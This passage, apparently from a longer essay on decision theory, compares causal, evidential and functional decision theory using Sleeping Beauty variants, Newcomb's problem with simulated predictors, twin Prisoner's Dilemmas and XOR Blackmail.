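CDT can go badly wrong when payoffs don't add up. In a game that Conitzer calls Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with her memory erased each time, and presses Left or Right. Her payout depends on how often she presses Right:

| Times she presses Right | Payout |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

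Suppose Beauty is sure she presses the same button on both of the other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises her payout from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing Right today raises her payout from $0 to $100. Under CDT, she therefore gains $100 by pressing Right, whatever she believes about the other days. She reasons this way every day, so she always presses Right and gets $100. Under EDT, she expects the other awakenings to match this one, so she presses Left and gets $200.

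This game has no coin toss, and halfers and thirders agree that each day has probability 1/3. So Beauty can't improve her result by changing how she updates.

Randomising helps a little. The best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 15% each time, which pays about $221 on average. If Beauty expects to do this, both buttons are equally good under CDT, so the policy is permitted. But CDT also permits her to press Right every time, because if she expects to do that, she has no reason to change.

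Conitzer designed the game as a reply to the philosopher James Shaw, who had used a similar one to argue for halving. In Shaw's game, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails. Always pressing Left pays $400 on heads and $100 on tails, for an average of $250, while always pressing Right pays $200 either way. If she presses a mix of buttons after tails, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that Right is $20 better whichever button she presses on other days, so she always presses Right. Shaw blamed the resulting loss on her beliefs, but Conitzer replied that failures of coordination can produce the same kind of loss when her beliefs are beyond dispute.

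He makes the point more sharply by adding a coin toss to Three Awakenings. Beauty has a 99% chance of playing the original game. Otherwise, she gets $100 each time she presses Left and nothing for pressing Right. If she has the right probabilities, she presses Right under CDT and averages $99. If she mistakenly thinks the second game is 99% likely, she presses Left and averages $201. She earns more because of her mistaken belief, but that doesn't make the belief correct.

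(Shaw's game is no help to a thirder who follows EDT. She values Left at ⅕ × $400 + ⅘ × $100 = $160 and Right at $200, so she presses Right too. She has given tails four times the weight of heads, although the payout after tails is a single sum for the whole run.)

### Suspecting that you are the prediction

CDT's failure to coordinate also costs its followers the million in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues ask whether different self-locating beliefs could fix this. If the predictor makes her forecast by running a simulation of you, you may be that simulation. Taking one box would then cause her to fill the opaque box. Suppose that you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. In dollars, one-boxing is better under CDT by:

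½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This works only if the simulation wants the real chooser to get the money, just as Beauty cares about what she wins on other days.

The dispute between halfers and thirders returns if the predictor is only 75% reliable. She might toss a coin, run a simulation if it lands tails, and fill the box at random if it lands heads. You have two "awakenings" if the coin lands tails and one if it lands heads. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box.

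But suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing is still the best policy, since it averages $750,000, compared with $650,000 for two-boxing. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $66,700. A halfer calculates that one-boxing is worse by $50,000, and so takes both boxes.

Real predictors and partners may not run simulations, and their behaviour may depend on yours in a more complicated way. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first decision, and counts as staying silent only if she does so both times. Silence costs Dorothea 2 units of utility, and Theodora's silence is worth 3 to her. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent at each awakening with probability:

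F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. So Dorothea can act as though there were seven of her, six of them simulations. As a thirder, she gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea.

Cooper and colleagues develop four ways of assigning such beliefs. Each requires something of F, the function that relates your policy to what the other party does:

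| Approach | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Treat the other party as running a fixed number of simulations of you | F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients |
| Use more and more simulations to get closer and closer to F | F is continuous |
| Use simulations that match F only for small changes to the policy you expect to follow | F is differentiable |
| Drop the simulations and give more weight to being a part of the world that responds more strongly to your policy | F is differentiable |

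Under the last approach, Generalised Generalised Thirding, your probability of being at a decision point is proportional to the number of times you expect that point to occur multiplied by a weight for how strongly what happens there responds to your policy.

For all the approaches except the one that uses closer and closer approximations, they prove that CDT permits a policy π exactly when, for every act a:

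∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0

The derivative measures how fast the policy's ex ante value rises as you shift a little probability towards a. CDT always permits the best policy, because no such shift can improve it. With the approximations, some sequence of policies that CDT permits approaches the best ones.

CDT doesn't always permit only the best policy, though. In Dorothea's case, a policy's ex ante value is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), and CDT permits three policies:

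| Probability of silence | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. CDT permits the worst policy because small changes to it in either direction make almost no difference. Someone with these beliefs who followed CDT would still need another way to choose among the three policies.

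The approach also fails if F can be discontinuous. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only for people who decide by tossing a fair coin. Tossing the coin is the best policy, but CDT permits it only if one-boxing and two-boxing look equally good. Your chance of being the real chooser favours two-boxing, so your chance of being the prediction would have to favour one-boxing by exactly as much. If someone doubled the money in the transparent box, you would have to change your beliefs about which of the two you are to restore the balance, but Cooper and colleagues don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on payoffs.

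Cooper and colleagues also prove the stronger result that there is a single problem in which CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The theory must take seriously the possibility that you are a copy if an exact copy of you may exist, and must give no probability to situations that can't arise. The positive results also assume that the other parties randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results don't hold without this assumption either.

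The resulting probabilities are hard to see as ordinary beliefs. You could describe a predictor who runs one simulation as running two and ignoring one. Your probability of being a simulation would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although the predictor had not changed and you would still take one box. Cooper and colleagues accept that infinitely many sets of beliefs will work.

Their ex ante standard is also evidential. A part of the world counts as depending on your policy if your policy is evidence about it, so a predictor who read your genes before you were born would count. The definition doesn't seem to exclude the lesion in the Smoking Lesion either. If your policy on smoking were evidence about the lesion, a follower of CDT could abstain because she thought she might be the lesion.

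### Choosing what a procedure outputs

Functional decision theory avoids these beliefs by changing what the agent supposes when she compares her options. *Functional Decision Theory* states the difference in terms of interventions. An intervention, written "do", sets one thing to a chosen value and changes only what depends on it. With x for what the agent has observed, she chooses the act a that maximises:

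CDT: E[u | do(my act = a), x]

Functional decision theory: E[u | do(my procedure's output on x = a)]

In Three Awakenings, the same procedure runs on the same input every day. The agent compares choosing Left all three times with choosing Right all three times, so she gets $200.

In Torture, John's procedure determines whether he pays after every red light, and so how often he sees red, but it doesn't affect the coin. Torture is therefore equally likely whether the procedure outputs "pay" or "refuse". Since paying costs him an average of $1.09, he should keep his dollar. CDT recommends the same act, because it also keeps the probability of torture the same for both acts.

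CDT and functional decision theory also agree that you should refuse to pay the $1,000 in XOR Blackmail. Under EDT, you should pay, because people who pay get the letter only when they have no termites. Under CDT, paying doesn't change your probability of having termites, so refusing saves you $1,000. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse because your procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether you have termites.

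If you refuse to pay and then find termites, CDT and functional decision theory disagree about what would have happened if you had paid. Under CDT, you would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been another $1,000 poorer, so the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. Under functional decision theory, you would still have had the termites, but the letter would never have come.

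The main objection is that this answer describes something impossible. If a procedure outputs "refuse" on some input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. Asking what would follow if it had output "pay" is like asking what would follow if the sum were different. *Functional Decision Theory* admits that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and calls this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. The theory's formula needs a map of everything that depends on the procedure's output, and nobody knows how to construct one in general.

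The reply is that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be necessarily true. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. This reply helps somewhat while the agent doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, but it helps less once she has worked that out, because she then has to suppose that something she has proved is false.

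Asking what would happen if she used a different procedure doesn't help her, because she would still need the same map. The predictor studied the procedure she actually has, so she would also have to suppose that the predictor had forecast the different one.

Functional decision theory also has the drawbacks of choosing policies in advance. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose also that she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of people who would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of $900, less than the $1,000 payment, so the theory tells you to refuse even after the program has started, when you know that refusing will cost you $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the theory would tell you to pay.

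Copies are the easiest case for functional decision theory, because two exact duplicates with the same evidence clearly run the same procedure on the same input. The theory is harder to apply to a twin who has lived apart from you for years and only tends to reason as you do. EDT requires only the probability that the twin will match you, but functional decision theory also requires a judgment about whether the twin's choice depends on your procedure or merely resembles its output. The observed rate of agreement could be the same either way.
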